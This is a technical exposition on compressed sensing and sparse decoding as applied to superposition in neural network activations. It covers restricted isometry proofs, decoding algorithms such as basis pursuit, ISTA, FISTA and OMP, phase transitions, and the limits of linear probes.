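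Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have δ₂ = 0.5. For instance, e₁ + e₂ has squared length 2, and its projection has squared length 1. The restricted isometry property fails at order 3 because (1, 1, 1) projects to zero.

### Why random projections have this property

In *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008) derive the property in three steps. Let the entries of W be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m.

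Start with a single vector z of length 1, fixed before anyone draws W. Each coordinate of Wz is a Gaussian number with variance 1/m, so ‖Wz‖² is an average of m squared standard Gaussians. Its expected value is 1, and averaging keeps it close to 1. The probability that it differs from 1 by t or more is at most

2 exp(−m(t²/4 − t³/6)).

In 2,304 dimensions the typical deviation is about 0.03, and the probability of a deviation of 0.25 is at most 2 × 10⁻¹³.

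Next, infinitely many vectors use only a given set of k concepts, so we cannot add up their failure probabilities. Instead, we choose a finite net of unit vectors such that every unit vector on these k concepts is within δ/4 of a net point. A net of (12/δ)ᵏ points is enough. We then add up the failure probabilities over the net with t = δ/2. Every net point has a projection of length between 1 − δ/2 and 1 + δ/2, except with probability at most 2(12/δ)ᵏ exp(−c₀m), where c₀ = (δ/2)²/4 − (δ/2)³/6.

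The bound then extends to the vectors between the net points. Let 1 + A be the greatest length to which W stretches any unit vector on these concepts. Any such vector z is a net point q plus a remainder of length at most δ/4, and the remainder uses the same k concepts, so W stretches it by a factor of at most 1 + A. Hence

1 + A ≤ 1 + δ/2 + (1 + A)δ/4,

and solving for A gives A ≤ δ. For the lower limit, subtract the longest possible remainder from the shortest net point. The projection of z has length at least 1 − δ/2 − (1 + δ)δ/4, which is at least 1 − δ. (The definition uses squared lengths, which only changes the constant.)

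Finally, allow any k of the N concepts to be active. There are at most (eN/k)ᵏ possible sets, where e is 2.718. Adding up over all of them gives a total failure probability of at most

2 exp(−c₀m + k[ln(eN/k) + ln(12/δ)]).

For a fixed δ, this probability is tiny once m exceeds a constant times k log(N/k). Baraniuk and colleagues obtain the same result when each entry of W is +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The argument also works if the vectors are sparse in some other orthonormal basis, because one can build the nets in that basis. A random W can therefore be chosen without knowing the basis, although the decoder still needs to know it.

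The logarithm in k log(N/k) comes from not knowing which concepts are active. For 10 active concepts, going from a million concepts to a billion multiplies the formula by only 1.6, while doubling the number of active concepts nearly doubles it. If N/m stays fixed, k can grow in proportion to m. With a hundred times as many concepts and dimensions, a hundred times as many concepts can be active, whereas the coherence certificate allows only ten times as many. A single linear readout for all sparse inputs also doesn't allow k to grow in proportion to m, because it requires m to grow almost as the square of k.

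The proof shows how m grows, but its constants are very loose. To keep 26-sparse vectors apart at N = 16,384 with δ = 1/2, the last formula requires nearly 40,000 dimensions, which is more than the number of concepts. A standard inequality for Gaussian matrices gives a much sharper bound. For any s fixed columns, the probability that W shrinks some combination of them to less than 1 − √(s/m) − t of its length is at most exp(−mt²/2). The difference between two 26-sparse vectors involves at most 52 concepts, so we set s = 52 and sum this probability over all sets of 52 concepts. In 2,304 dimensions, W then keeps all pairs of 26-sparse vectors at least 0.28 times as far apart as they were, except with a probability below one in a million. This lower bound on the distance ratio stays positive up to k = 58, whereas the coherence argument gave a guarantee only up to k = 4 for the same random directions.

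### Why fewer dimensions cannot be enough

No W can improve on k log(N/k) dimensions by more than a constant factor. For the restricted isometry property, a comparison of volumes shows this. We can choose at least (N/4k)^(k/2) sets of k concepts such that any two sets share fewer than k/2 members. Each set defines a vector of length 1, with the value 1/√k on the set's members and zero elsewhere. Any two of these vectors differ in more than k positions, so they are more than 1 apart.

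Suppose W has the property of order 2k with δ = 1/2. The projections then have length at most 1.22 and are more than 0.71 apart. Balls of radius 0.35 around them do not overlap, and they all fit into one ball of radius 1.58. In m dimensions, volume grows as the m-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most about 4.5ᵐ small balls. Comparing this with the number of vectors gives

m ≥ (k/3) ln(N/4k), approximately.

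For 10 active concepts out of a million, this requires 34 dimensions, compared with 20 from counting alone. The difference grows without limit as N increases.

Baraniuk and colleagues connect the lower bound to older geometric results that apply to every W and every decoder. Garnaev and Gluskin showed that the null space of any m-by-N matrix contains a vector v whose entries have absolute values that add up to at most 1 but whose length is at least a constant times √((log(N/m) + 1)/m). Both v and −v project to zero, so a decoder returns the same answer for both, and its error on at least one of them is no smaller than the length of v. Suppose a decoder handles approximately sparse vectors well, meaning its error is at most a constant times 1/√k whenever the absolute values of the entries of z add up to at most 1. This error bound applies to v and −v, so it must be at least the length of v.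 Therefore k can be at most a constant times m/(log(N/m) + 1), which is the same law solved for k.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and nearly orthogonal directions

Writers on superposition often cite two related facts about high-dimensional space. The first is the *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, which states that any finite set of points can be mapped into m dimensions with every squared distance between them changing by at most a fraction t, provided that m exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of points, divided by t². The required m does not depend on the original dimension N. The lemma can be proved with a random W by applying the bound for a single vector to the difference between each pair of points. A million points have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so 2,304 random dimensions preserve all their squared distances to within 25% with a probability of about 90%.

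The lemma applies only to points chosen before W is drawn, whether or not they are sparse. A decoder could use it to recognize which of a million known inputs produced h, but not to decode a new combination of concepts. Restricted isometry covers infinitely many sparse vectors at once, and the proof above establishes it by applying the same concentration bound to a net of points for each support.

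Conversely, Krahmer and Ward (2011) show that if W has the restricted isometry property of order k, randomly flipping the signs of its columns gives a matrix that, with high probability, preserves the lengths of any fixed set of about eᵏ points. The random signs matter because W has null vectors, so someone who knew W could choose two dense points that differ by a null vector, and W would map both to the same point.

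A space of m dimensions also has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles. If we allow inner products of up to 0.2, we can choose about 10¹⁷ directions at random in 4,000 dimensions, far more than a million. But with inner products that large, the certificate covers only 2 active concepts. Shi and colleagues stress that keeping pairs of directions nearly at right angles does not by itself guarantee that sums of them can be decoded. In the example of spikes and waves, every pair of directions is within 0.06 degrees of a right angle, but two different sets of 1,000 directions have the same sum.

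### Noise and approximate sparsity

Real activation vectors contain noise, and real concept vectors may have many small coordinates. Candes and colleagues cover both cases with a decoder that runs in reasonable time. Among all vectors whose projections are within ε of h, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Call its answer ẑ, and let zₖ be the vector z with all but its k largest coordinates set to zero. If δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, then

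‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ C₁ε + C₂‖z − zₖ‖₁/√k,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v. For δ₄ₖ = 1/5, the constants are about 12.04 and 8.77. If z is exactly k-sparse, the tail term vanishes and C₁ improves to 8.82.

We first take z to be exactly sparse. The projections of ẑ and z are within 2ε of each other, so W maps the error ẑ − z to a vector of length at most 2ε. Since the sum of absolute values is no larger for ẑ than for z, the sum of the error's absolute values outside the support of z can't exceed the sum inside it. The error is therefore concentrated on a few coordinates, and restricted isometry prevents W from shrinking such a vector much, so the error itself must be short.

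The noise term C₁ε is within a constant factor of the best possible. Candes and colleagues compare the decoder with an oracle decoder that is given the set of active concepts and only has to fit their strengths. Noise that lies along the active directions still gives the oracle an error of about ε. Not knowing which concepts are active raises the error by a constant factor, which does not grow with the number of concepts as long as the condition on W holds.

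The tail term measures how far z is from being k-sparse, and it can be large even if the tail is short. In the earlier example, the cheerful cat has an extra 0.0001 on every other concept. This tail has a length of only 0.1, but its absolute values add up to 100. With k = 2 the tail term is about 620, for a vector of length 1.2, so the bound is useless. Treating the projection of the tail as noise gives a better bound. If W is random and drawn independently of z, the projected tail still has a length of about 0.1, which bounds the error at about 0.9. In a trained network even this may fail. If all the concept directions had an inner product of just 0.05 with some common vector, the tail would add 5 to h along that vector, much more than the cheerful cat itself contributes.

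The theorem works well for vectors whose coordinates fall off quickly. If the j-th largest coordinate is at most a constant times j⁻ʳ, with r above 1, the tail term shrinks in proportion to k^(1/2 − r). The error from keeping only the k largest coordinates of z shrinks at the same rate, so without noise the decoder does almost as well as copying those coordinates directly from z.

With N = 16,384 and m = 2,304, as in our example, we can use the inequality for Gaussian matrices to confirm that W satisfies δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2 for one active concept, but not for two. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and algorithms succeed on typical random problems with far more active concepts.

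### Applying the guarantees to a trained network

All the proofs that reach k log(N/k) assume that W is random. A network learns its concept directions during training, and nobody has proved that these directions have the restricted isometry property. Shi and colleagues point out that a learned W could have this property without being random, but this needs checking. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite somewhat encouraging experiments in which toy networks learned directions that resemble an equiangular tight frame, though only in certain cases and on synthetic data with independent concepts.

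A structured matrix still needs to be checked. Candes and colleagues report that m randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix satisfy their condition for k up to a constant times m/(log N)⁶. For a million concepts, (log N)⁶ is about 7 million, so the formula is of little use in 4,000 dimensions unless the constant is enormous.

Checking the restricted isometry property directly is infeasible. For 26-sparse vectors and 16,384 concepts, it would mean examining about 10¹⁵¹ sets of 52 directions, and computing the constant δₖ is NP-hard in general. Bounding δₖ through pairwise overlaps is easy, but it only gives the coherence certificate again, with its sparsity limit near √m. Baraniuk and colleagues explain that random matrices have the property because of subtle cancellations that such bounds ignore.

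But the property can be easy to refute. If one pair of concept directions has an inner product of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), every δₖ from order 2 upwards is at least 0.5. The sum δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ is then at least 2, so the stability theorem does not apply for any k. This will happen if a network gives related concepts such as "cat" and "lynx" directions this similar. Decoding may still work for inputs without either animal, because the theorem's condition is meant to ensure success on every sparse vector, including combinations of concepts that no text contains. A proof limited to combinations that do occur would require knowing which concepts appear together.

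## How a sparse vector is decoded

Suppose we know W and h and want the solution of h = Wz with the fewest non-zero coordinates. The direct method checks every set of k concepts to see whether some combination of their directions equals h. With 10 active concepts out of a million, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets to check. Finding the best fit to h with at most k active concepts is NP-hard in general (Mendoza-Smith, 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*), but that result concerns the worst choices of W and h. Practical decoders succeed when W is favourable. They either replace the count of non-zero coordinates with something easier to minimise or build up the set of active concepts one at a time.

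### Basis pursuit

Take three concepts in two dimensions, with directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.707, 0.707). Only the third concept is active, at strength 1, so z = (0, 0, 1) and h = (0.707, 0.707). The null space consists of the multiples of (0.707, 0.707, −1), and the solutions of h = Wz are therefore

z = (0.707(1 − t), 0.707(1 − t), t)

for any number t.

The least-squares method picks the shortest solution. The squared length is (1 − t)² + t², which is smallest at t = 0.5, where the solution is (0.354, 0.354, 0.5). All three concepts appear active. Squaring penalizes one large coordinate more than several small ones, so the dense solution has squared length 0.5, while the true vector has squared length 1.

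*Basis pursuit* finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖z‖₁. Here the sum is 1.414|1 − t| + |t|, which falls from 1.41 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1 and then rises, so basis pursuit correctly returns (0, 0, 1). The problem becomes a linear program if we write z = p − q, where p and q have no negative coordinates, and minimise the sum of all their entries subject to linear equations. Standard solvers do this in polynomial time.

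The geometry explains why the answer is sparse. In three dimensions, the vectors whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most c fill an octahedron with corners on the axes. As c grows from 0, the octahedron first touches the line of solutions at c = 1, at the corner (0, 0, 1). A growing ball, which has no corners, first touches the same line at the dense point (0.354, 0.354, 0.5). In N dimensions, the octahedron becomes a *cross-polytope*. Its corners are 1-sparse, the points on its edges are at most 2-sparse, and the points on a face of dimension k − 1 are at most k-sparse. For any h, at least one minimiser has no more than m non-zero coordinates, so a sparse answer does not by itself show that the true vector was sparse.

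If the true vector is instead (0.707, 0.707, 0), it has the same projection as (0, 0, 1), so basis pursuit again returns (0, 0, 1), which is now wrong. An exhaustive search for the fewest non-zero coordinates returns the same wrong answer. If the three concepts were cats, Africa and lions, both methods would return lions for a text about a pet cat in Africa.

Whether basis pursuit succeeds also depends on the signs of the entries. It correctly decodes (0.707, −0.707, 0), which has the same support as the vector it failed to decode, because every other solution has a larger sum of absolute values.

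### The null space property

W has the *null space property* of order k if

∑ᵢ∈S |vᵢ| < ∑ᵢ∉S |vᵢ|

for every non-zero v with Wv = 0 and every set S of at most k concepts. In other words, no null vector has half or more of its total absolute value on k coordinates. Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if W has this property.

To see that the property is sufficient, suppose z is zero outside S and z + v is another solution. On S, adding v lowers the sum of absolute values by at most ∑ᵢ∈S |vᵢ|. Outside S, it raises the sum by ∑ᵢ∉S |vᵢ|. By the property, the increase is larger than the decrease, so z has the smaller sum.

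Conversely, suppose the inequality fails for some v and S. As in the proof of the spark condition, we can write v as a − b, where a has its support in S and b has its support outside S, so a and b have the same projection. The vector a is k-sparse, but its sum of absolute values is at least as large as that of b, so a is not the unique solution to basis pursuit.

In the example, the null vector is v = (0.707, 0.707, −1). The property holds at order 1 because the largest entry has absolute value 1, which is less than 1.41, the sum of the other two. It fails at order 2 because, with S = {1, 2}, the entries in S add up to 1.41, while the entry outside S has absolute value 1. This v is the difference between (0.707, 0.707, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

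The coherence certificate of Donoho and Elad follows in a few lines. If Wv = 0, taking the inner product with wᵢ shows that vᵢ is minus the sum of the other coordinates, each multiplied by the overlap of its direction with wᵢ. Hence |vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), which rearranges to

|vᵢ| ≤ ‖v‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ).

Any k coordinates therefore account for less than half of ‖v‖₁ if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. In the example, μ = 0.707, so k can be at most 1. The third coordinate of the null vector meets the bound exactly, so the certificate cannot be improved for these directions.

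### Noise and shrinkage

If h contains noise, insisting on h = Wz forces the decoder to explain the noise with concepts. A common alternative, the LASSO, minimises

½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the positive number λ sets how heavily strengths count against the fit.

This penalty makes the recovered strengths too small, a bias called *shrinkage*. In the example with λ = 0.1, if concept 3 has strength c and the others are zero, the error plus the penalty is ½(1 − c)² + 0.1c. The minimum is at c = 0.9, although the true strength is 1. At c = 1 the fit is perfect, but lowering the strength by a small amount d reduces the penalty by 0.1d and adds only d²/2 to the error. When a concept is active alone, its recovered strength is too low by λ, here 0.1, whatever its true strength. That is 10% of a strength of 1 but half of a strength of 0.2. A concept with a true strength below 0.1 is recovered as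 zero.

A penalty on the number of active concepts would not shrink the strengths, because it would be the same for a strength of 0.9 as for a strength of 1. One can also undo the shrinkage by keeping the support that the LASSO finds and refitting the strengths by least squares, which restores the value 1 in the example. Refitting does not correct a wrong support.

### ISTA and FISTA

The *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA) finds the LASSO's minimum by repeating a simple step. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, credits it to Daubechies and colleagues in 2004. Its inputs are h, W, λ and a step size τ, and it usually starts from z = 0. Each step computes

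u = z + τWᵀ(h − Wz)

and then moves every coordinate of u towards zero by τλ, replacing it with zero if it would cross. The vector h − Wz is the *residual*, the part of h that the current estimate leaves unexplained, and multiplying it by Wᵀ takes its inner product with each concept direction. The algorithm converges if τ is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW.

For the three directions L = 2, so we can take τ = 0.5, again with λ = 0.1. Starting from zero, Wᵀh = (0.707, 0.707, 1) and u = (0.354, 0.354, 0.5), which happens to be the least-squares solution. Subtracting τλ = 0.05 from each coordinate gives

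z = (0.304, 0.304, 0.45).

All three concepts are still active after this step. Each further step lowers the first two strengths by about 0.007 and raises the third by about 0.010. The first two reach zero at step 43, and the third then settles at 0.9.

Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, explain why repetition helps when the directions are random. The first readout, Wᵀh, is roughly z plus Gaussian noise of variance ‖z‖²/m in each coordinate. This noise is interference from the active concepts. Thresholding sets most inactive concepts to zero, and in the next round the interference comes only from the remaining error, so it is weaker. (The encoder of a sparse autoencoder makes a single learned pass instead.)

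FISTA, which Vompa credits to Beck and Teboulle in 2009, takes the same step from a point further along the direction of the last change. It replaces z in the update with

zₜ + ((sₜ − 1)/sₜ₊₁)(zₜ − zₜ₋₁),

where s₁ = 1 and sₜ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4sₜ²))/2. The guaranteed gap between the current and the minimum value of the LASSO objective then shrinks as 1/t² instead of 1/t. In the example, FISTA removes the two false concepts at step 16. It approaches the same minimum as ISTA, so the strengths shrink just as much.

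### Matching pursuit and hard thresholding

*Orthogonal matching pursuit* (OMP) builds the support one concept at a time, given h, W and k:

1. Start with no concepts and the residual r = h.
2. Add the concept whose direction has the largest absolute inner product with r.
3. Refit the strengths of all chosen concepts to h by least squares, and let r be what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k concepts or r is short enough.

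Plain matching pursuit skips the refitting, so it may select the same concept several times. In the example, the inner products are 0.707, 0.707 and 1. OMP selects concept 3, fits strength 1 and finishes in one step without shrinkage.

But OMP never removes a concept it has chosen. Let z = (2, 0, 1), so that h = (2.707, 0.707). OMP correctly chooses concept 1 first and gives it strength 2.707, which leaves the residual (0, 0.707). The inner product of this residual is 0.707 with w₂ but only 0.5 with w₃, so OMP adds concept 2 and returns (2.707, 0.707, 0), which reproduces h exactly but has the wrong support. Basis pursuit decodes this vector correctly, since the true strengths add up to 3 and those from OMP to 3.41.

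Low coherence rules out such errors. If the largest strength has absolute value a, the inner product of its concept direction with h has absolute value at least a(1 − (k − 1)μ), while that of any inactive direction is at most akμ. The first choice is therefore correct if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the same limit as for basis pursuit. The residual remains a combination of active directions, so the same argument applies to later choices.

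*Iterative hard thresholding* corrects all coordinates at once, as ISTA does, but then keeps the k largest in absolute value unchanged and sets the rest to zero. In *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, Blumensath and Davies (2008) rescale W so that it doesn't lengthen sparse vectors, which has the same effect as choosing a small enough τ. With τ = 0.5 and k = 1, the estimates in the example are (0, 0, 0.5), (0, 0, 0.75), (0, 0, 0.875) and so on. The error halves at each step, so the third coordinate approaches its full strength of 1.

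Blumensath and Davies prove a similar rate in general. If the restricted isometry constant δ₃ₖ is below about 0.067 and the noise has length ε, the error after t steps is at most 2⁻ᵗ‖z‖ + 4ε. For ‖z‖ = 1 and ε = 0.01, seven steps bring the error below 0.05. But 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions don't meet this condition for any k, because their coherence of about 0.12 already makes the constant too large. Blumensath and Davies also caution that their algorithm did worse in numerical tests than OMP and basis pursuit, even though OMP had no comparable guarantee. The guarantee has to cover the hardest sparse vector, so it may not be a good guide to performance on typical ones.

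The table lists the remaining practical differences. Multiplying by W or Wᵀ takes up to Nm scalar multiplications, or about 38 million for the random matrix just mentioned.

| Procedure | Inputs besides h and W | Stopping rule | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | None, or a noise level | The solver reaches the minimum | A linear program with 2N unknowns | Another solution has a smaller sum |
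| ISTA | λ and τ | z hardly changes | Two multiplications by W or Wᵀ per step | Strengths too small; false concepts if stopped early |
| FISTA | λ and τ | z hardly changes | As for ISTA, with fewer steps | As for ISTA |
| OMP | k or a residual limit | k concepts, or a short residual | One multiplication by Wᵀ and a least-squares fit per concept | An early wrong choice stays |
| Hard thresholding | k and τ | A short residual, or no further progress | As for ISTA, plus finding the k largest entries | The support settles on the wrong concepts |

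### The sharp change from success to failure

The geometry of basis pursuit also shows how often it succeeds. In the example, W sends the six corners of the octahedron to w₁, w₂, w₃ and their negatives, which form a hexagon. All six are still corners, so basis pursuit decodes every 1-sparse vector. But the octahedron has 12 edges and the hexagon has only 6. The edge between w₁ and w₂, for example, runs through the hexagon's interior, so basis pursuit fails to decode multiples of (0.707, 0.707, 0). With two active concepts, it therefore succeeds for half of the combinations of support and signs. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) gives the general rule that the fraction of such combinations that basis pursuit decodes equals the fraction of the corresponding faces of the cross-polytope that remain faces after projection.

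For a W with independent Gaussian entries, this fraction has a *phase transition*. As N grows with m/N and k/m fixed, the fraction of surviving faces tends to 1 if k/m is below a critical value and to 0 if k/m is above it. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives a critical value of 0.3848 when there are half as many dimensions as concepts. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 concepts, basis pursuit could thus typically decode about 380 active concepts. If it must succeed for every support and every choice of signs, the corresponding value is 0.0894, or about 90 active concepts. *Living on the edge* (2013) still listed the existence of a sharp transition for this stricter requirement as an open question.

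Donoho, Maleki and Montanari found a formula that agrees with the critical curve to within numerical precision. Let δ = m/N, and let g(x) = (1 + x²)Φ(−x) − xφ(x), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The critical k/m is the maximum over x ≥ 0 of

(1 − κg(x)/δ) / (1 + x² − κg(x)),

with κ = 2 when coordinates can have either sign. For 16,384 concepts in 2,304 dimensions, this gives about 490 active concepts. The coherence certificate covered 4 for the same kind of matrix. When N is much larger than m, the critical k is close to m/(2 ln(N/m)), so a million concepts in 4,000 dimensions allow about 360 to be active at once. These limits apply to typical sparse vectors without noise.

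Donoho and Tanner tested how far the result depends on Gaussian entries by solving 2,948,000 random problems with eight other kinds of matrix, including matrices of zeros and ones and matrices made of random rows of a Fourier-like transform. With N up to 1,600, the points of 50% success lay almost on the theoretical curves. Differences from the Gaussian results were small but statistically significant, and they shrank as N grew. The width of the zone between success and failure also shrank, in proportion to 1/√N. The agreement does not extend to every matrix. It fails, for example, when every entry of W is 1. For learned directions with clusters of related concepts, the curve serves only as a point of comparison.

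Some fast versions of iterative thresholding lower the threshold as the error falls. Donoho and colleagues report that these fail at a smaller k than basis pursuit, even with the best tuning. To fix this, they introduced *approximate message passing*, which adds to each new residual the previous one multiplied by the number of active coordinates divided by m. In tests with N = 1,000, this version failed at the same k as basis pursuit. Donoho and colleagues had predicted its error at each step with a simple recursion. Bayati and Montanari (2010) later proved the recursion correct for Gaussian matrices in the limit of large N, in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*.

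### The gain from non-negative coordinates

If no coordinate of z can be negative, basis pursuit can be restricted to non-negative solutions. This removes many rival solutions, because a null vector added to z must not be negative on any inactive concept. κ becomes 1 in the critical formula. At N = 2m, the critical k/m rises from 0.3848 to 0.5581, a gain of 45%. For 16,384 concepts in 2,304 dimensions, the critical number of active concepts rises from about 490 to 638.

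The advantage shrinks as the ratio of concepts to dimensions grows. Both curves approach 1/(2 ln(N/m)), and for a million concepts in 4,000 dimensions the gain is only from about 360 to 410 active concepts. In the three-direction example, basis pursuit with this restriction decodes every non-negative vector with concepts 1 and 3 active, or 2 and 3. It still fails on (0.707, 0.707, 0), because the rival solution (0, 0, 1) is also non-negative.

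## What a linear probe can read

The procedures in the last section run a new search for a sparse concept vector for each input. A *linear probe* instead takes a weighted sum of the activations, with the same weights for every input. Researchers fit probes to test whether a layer contains some concept. A neuron in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum, so the limits of probes also apply to what the network can pick out in a single step.

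### Representation and access

Garg and colleagues distinguish *linear representation* from *linear accessibility*. Linear representation means that h = Wz. Linear accessibility means that each concept i has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with h is within ε of zᵢ for every input in a stated set. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation. Reading concept i with a probe requires linear accessibility, but steering a model requires only linear representation, because adding wᵢ to h has the same effect as raising zᵢ by 1.

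Substituting h = Wz into the probe's output gives

⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩ + ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from other active concepts. A good probe therefore has an inner product near 1 with its own concept's direction and near 0 with the other concepts' directions, though it need not point along its own concept's direction.

Suppose the direction for cats is w₁ = (1, 0) and the direction for cheerfulness is w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The cheerful cat, with strengths 1 and 0.7, gives h = (1.42, 0.56). Measuring h along w₁ yields 1.42, which is 0.42 too high because w₂ is not perpendicular to w₁. The probe b₁ = (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to w₂ and yields exactly 1, and b₂ = (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to w₁ and yields exactly 0.7. But b₁ would be a poor choice for steering. It equals 1.56w₁ − 0.94w₂, so adding it to h makes the text more about cats and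 also much less cheerful.

Garg and colleagues show how far the two vectors can diverge. Take nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, one for each concept, and two more, a and b, that are nearly perpendicular to all of these and to each other. Let

wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b.

The shared part 3a dominates every concept direction, so any two directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes. The probes work because ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩ is close to 1 and ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is close to 0, even though a probe and its own concept's direction have a cosine of only about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. These probes can read many active concepts, although a coherence of 0.9 limits the certificate of Donoho and Elad to one. In this arrangement, the small overlaps among the starting vectors can grow 16-fold, so the construction uses up to 256 times as many dimensions to compensate.

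Such arrangements depend on long vectors. If all probes and concept directions have length 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, the cosine between a probe and its own concept's direction must be at least 0.9. If no error is permitted, each probe must equal its concept's direction and the directions of different concepts must be perpendicular, which is possible only if there are no more concepts than dimensions (N ≤ m).

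A linear probe can read a concept that the network doesn't use. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random one-layer networks allow a linear readout of whether any two given inputs are both active, even though nobody trained the networks to compute this.

### Two concepts on one line

When the number of concepts N exceeds the number of dimensions m, no set of probes can remove all the interference. The inner products ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ form an N-by-N matrix, BᵀW. Perfect probes would make this matrix the identity, which has rank N, but BᵀW has rank at most m.

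The smallest case is the earlier example h = z₁ − z₂, with two yes-or-no concepts that are each present independently with probability p. The variance of each concept is p(1 − p), the variance of h is twice that, and the covariance of z₁ with h is p(1 − p). The best linear estimate of z₁ is therefore p + h/2, and the fraction of variance that it explains is the squared correlation,

(p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2.

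The fraction doesn't depend on p. Among inputs with only one concept present, if the readout rises by some amount when concept 1 is present, it must fall by the same amount when concept 2 is present, even though z₁ is then zero. A weight of 1 on h is exact when only concept 1 is present and off by 1 when only concept 2 is. A weight of 0 reverses these errors, and 1/2 is the compromise. It stays the same as p falls because both kinds of input become rarer at the same rate.

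The nonlinear decoder from the earlier example avoids this conflict by using a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It is wrong only when both concepts are present, so the fraction of variance it explains approaches 1 as p falls. At p = 0.01, the mean squared error for each concept is 0.00495 with the best linear readout and 0.0001 with the ReLU.

With linear readouts, sharing the dimension doesn't reduce the total error, which is p(1 − p), the same as if the layer stored only concept 1 and the decoder always output the average for concept 2. With the ReLU, the total is 2p². Shi and colleagues compare this with an error of p for storing one concept exactly and always reading the other as absent. Sharing has the lower error of these two when p is below 1/2.

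Adding a ReLU to each readout doesn't make it as accurate as a sparse decoder. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, an input with only concept 1 active gives readouts of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU corrects to (1, 0, 0). But z = (1, 1, 0) gives readouts of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0). This identifies the active concepts but halves their strengths. The decoder described earlier, which subtracts the smallest coordinate from any solution, recovers (1, 1, 0) exactly.

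### Why a low score can be misleading

The factor of one half is a case of a general limit. Shi and colleagues show that if N concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear readouts from m dimensions have a total squared error of at least (N − m) times the variance of one concept. The readouts therefore explain at most m/N of a concept's variance on average. For a million concepts in 4,000 dimensions, this limit is 0.4%, however sparse the concept vectors are.

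A linear probe can still read the concepts. Suppose that the concepts have random directions in m = 4,000 dimensions, about 10 are active at strength 1, and each probe equals its own concept's direction. The probe then reads about 1 if its concept is present and about 0 if it is absent. Each active concept adds interference with variance of about 1/m, so the total has a standard deviation of about √(10/4,000) = 0.05. A threshold at 0.5 is ten standard deviations from either value, so it will almost never give the wrong answer.

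The explained variance is nevertheless only 0.4%. The concept is present on one input in 100,000, so its variance is about 0.00001, while the interference occurs on almost every input and has a variance of 0.0025. To minimize squared error, the readout has to shrink its output to about 0.004 when the concept is fully present. So, as Shi and colleagues point out, a low score for a linear probe does not show that a concept is absent from the layer.

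### Probes that must work on every sparse input

Garg and colleagues ask for more than accuracy on most inputs. They want one probe for each concept, with an error below ε on every k-sparse concept vector whose strengths lie between −1 and 1. They call this linear compressed sensing and prove that a number of dimensions of order

k² log N / ε²

is enough. The proof uses random directions, with each entry equal to 1/√m or −1/√m, and sets every probe equal to its concept's direction. If no two directions have an inner product of ε/k or more in absolute value, then k active concepts together cause an interference below ε.

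It remains to find how many dimensions keep all the overlaps that small. For two random directions, the probability of an overlap above μ is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most N² exp(−mμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and allowing a failure probability of q gives

m = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln N + ln(1/q)).

Because the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of concepts for fixed k and ε. Each additional active concept requires many more dimensions. With a million concepts, ε = 0.5 and q = 0.01, this formula allows only 3 active concepts in 4,000 dimensions.

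The k² comes from assuming that all the overlaps add up with the same sign. One might hope that a cleverer choice of directions and probes could avoid this, but Garg and colleagues prove that it can hardly do better. Provided that ε > k^(3/2)·√(5/N), the number of dimensions must be at least a constant times

(k²/log k) · log(N/k),

where the constant depends on ε. The bound covers every W and every set of probes, including probes that differ from the concept directions. A sparse decoder needs only about k log(N/k).

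The proof of this bound uses the matrix BᵀW. Its diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, because each probe has to read its own concept when that concept is active alone. By a theorem Noga Alon published in 2003, a square matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. BᵀW has rank at most m, so if m is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k. An argument based on overlaps between concept directions would not prove the bound, because the directions can overlap heavily without harm, as in the example with a and b.

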